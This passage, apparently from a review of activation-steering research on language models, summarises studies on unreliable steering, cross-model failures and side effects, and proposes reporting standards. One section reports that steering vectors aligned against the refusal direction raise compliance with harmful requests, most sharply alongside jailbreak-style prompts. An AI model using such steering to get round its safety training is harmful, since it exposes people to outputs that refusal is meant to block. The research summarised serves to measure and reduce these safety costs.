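Steering can also backfire on some inputs even when its average effect is positive. For example, if a vector raises the preference for the intended answer by 3 on two thirds of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average is an increase of 1.67.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues were the first to measure the effect of steering on each input separately, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They tested CAA on 40 multiple-choice datasets in Llama-2-7B-chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

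Some of the variation came from which letter labelled the intended answer. The contrast pairs were balanced, so the letters cancelled out in the vector. The models still responded more strongly to steering when the intended answer was "B" in one corrigibility dataset and "A" in one about self-awareness. Balancing the training pairs can't fix this, because the bias lies in how the model reacts to the vector.

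Tan and colleagues found more encouraging results when they changed the prompt. They built each vector with a plain prompt, then tested it with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering mostly worked well on the same datasets with and without these instructions, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Vectors carried over somewhat better between prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. This is a drawback, because people usually want steering for behaviour the model doesn't show by itself.

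The same datasets also tended to be easy to steer in both models, which suggests that ease of steering depends more on the behaviour or its examples than on the model. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines what makes a dataset easy to steer, using 36 of these datasets and Llama-2-7B-chat. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

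Steering did well on datasets whose pairs agree in direction and whose positive and negative activations separate cleanly. The paper measures agreement as the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. In the earlier example with differences of (2, 0) and (−1, 1), the cosines are 0.71 and 0, and their average of 0.35 suggests that the pairs don't share a direction. Researchers can check both agreement and separation before steering with little extra computation, because they already have the activations they need.

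Rewording the prompts made less difference to performance. Seven ways of presenting the same examples produced vectors that performed about equally well, even though the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

### Do the results hold across models?

Four models is a lot for a steering paper. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36, from 14 families and with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They didn't test CAA, probes or masks, however. Their three methods were:

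- *function vectors*, in the version built from attention-head outputs
- *task vectors*, which replace an activation with one from a prompt that contains worked examples
- *DoLa*, which leaves the activations alone and contrasts the final layer's predictions with an earlier layer's

The first two should let a model do a simple task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples in its prompt.

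| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Tuning more than doubled the success of function vectors at the 90% level, so a failure with default settings doesn't show that a model can't be steered. The figures are also optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues report results from the best settings for each model and task. DoLa clearly improved truthfulness in Pythia and in the first Llama model, on which its inventors had tested it, but did little or nothing in most others.

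In a Mistral model, the function vector for capital cities didn't work until it combined 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation out of English also needed many heads, while some other tasks needed few. Inference-Time Intervention and SADI edit only a few heads, but they choose them differently and for other purposes. This result is therefore not evidence against them, but it is a reason to test how many heads they need in each new model.

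### Effects on other behaviours, including safety

The angle between two steering vectors barely predicts how much steering one behaviour disturbs the other. Raj tested this on all 42 ordered pairs of behaviours, at seven depths in each of the four models, with every vector scaled to 20% of the residual stream's typical length. The cosine between the vectors had a weak rank correlation with the signed effect on the second behaviour (0.29) and almost none with the size of that effect (0.04). A positive cosine therefore makes a push in the same direction somewhat more likely, but a small cosine doesn't mean the second behaviour will be unaffected.

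The link is much stronger for refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using CAA vectors for traits with no obvious connection to safety. Depending on the trait, steering raised the share of harmful requests that a model complied with by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The largest changes came when the prompts also tried to bypass the model's safety training; otherwise, the changes were usually below 15 points.

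The cosine between a trait's vector and the refusal direction predicted most of this change in five of the six models, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95, but none of it in the smallest model. Raj's correlation was weak, and the results likely differ partly because Li, Fastowski and colleagues chose their refusal direction from many candidates for how well it controlled refusal. An angle to a direction with a known effect should be more informative than an angle between two averages.

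Removing the part of a steering vector that lies along the refusal direction consistently reduced the effect on safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) argues that removing one known direction isn't reliable enough, but that the harmful and useful parts of a vector can be separated.

Siu and colleagues steered models towards less hallucination, less bias or less refusal and measured how other behaviours changed. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or keeping them talking, changed most, along with moral and political judgements. In Llama 3.1 these changes exceeded 10 points on average. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right, so a developer can't infer the side effects in one model from those in another. Their score counts improvements as well as harm, so it measures all unintended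 change, not just damage.

They also tried the gate from conditional activation steering. It generally kept the effect on the target and reduced the side effects but didn't remove them. It worked worst for bias, where the prompts look so much like ordinary instructions that the gate opened too often.

### Which methods these findings cover

Nearly all of this evidence comes from difference vectors:

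| Finding | Methods tested |
|---|---|
| Accuracy caps and the loss on GSM8K (Raj) | CAA |
| Inputs that move the wrong way (Tan and colleagues) | CAA |
| Agreement between pairs predicts success (*Understanding (Un)Reliability*) | CAA |
| Many directions work nearly as well (Luo, Liang and Xuan) | CAA |
| Overlap with the refusal direction (Li, Fastowski and colleagues) | CAA |
| Changes in social and moral behaviour (Siu and colleagues) | Differences of means and principal components, added or projected out, with and without a gate |
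| Failure across many models (Da Silva and colleagues) | Function vectors, task vectors, DoLa |

None of these studies includes a mask or a probe-placed intervention, so they don't show what share of inputs SADI pushes the wrong way. Multiplication can backfire in its own way, so the share could be higher or lower than a third. There is some direct evidence on accuracy: SADI lost far less than CAA on mathematics in the outside test described with the masks, and SteerScope's side-effect scores cover a probe's weights and AUSteer. *Understanding (Un)Reliability* predicts that its results will extend to trained constant vectors, but not necessarily to edits that use matrices.

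### What a steering experiment should report

Luo, Liang and Xuan propose a six-step protocol for testing whether an effect is specific to its vector. Together with the failures described above, it suggests a minimum for any steering method:

1. **The whole edit.** This means the form, the estimator, the examples, the layer and component, the token positions and the coefficient, with the size of the edit relative to the activation it changes.
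2. **How the researcher chose the settings.** The choice should use separate data, and the final test should come after it, with no further tuning. Cases where no setting qualified belong in the results.
3. **The spread of effects.** An average needs the share of inputs that moved the wrong way beside it, and multiple-choice results need a breakdown by answer position.
4. **Side effects at the same setting.** At least one test should be outside the set used for tuning, and at least one should require a long written answer. Refusal of both harmful and harmless requests belongs here even when the target has nothing to do with safety.
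5. **Controls with matched disruption.** Random directions are the minimum. Shuffled vectors need their cosines with the real one, and the reversed vector should reverse the effect. For a mask, the natural control is a random mask of the same size, with its coefficient set to give the same KL divergence.
6. **Written answers.** People should check a sample of the judge's scores, and answers that never end should count as failures.
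7. **A prompt that asks for the same behaviour,** scored on the same tests.
8. **Results for each model separately.** A pooled average can hide a model in which the method does nothing.
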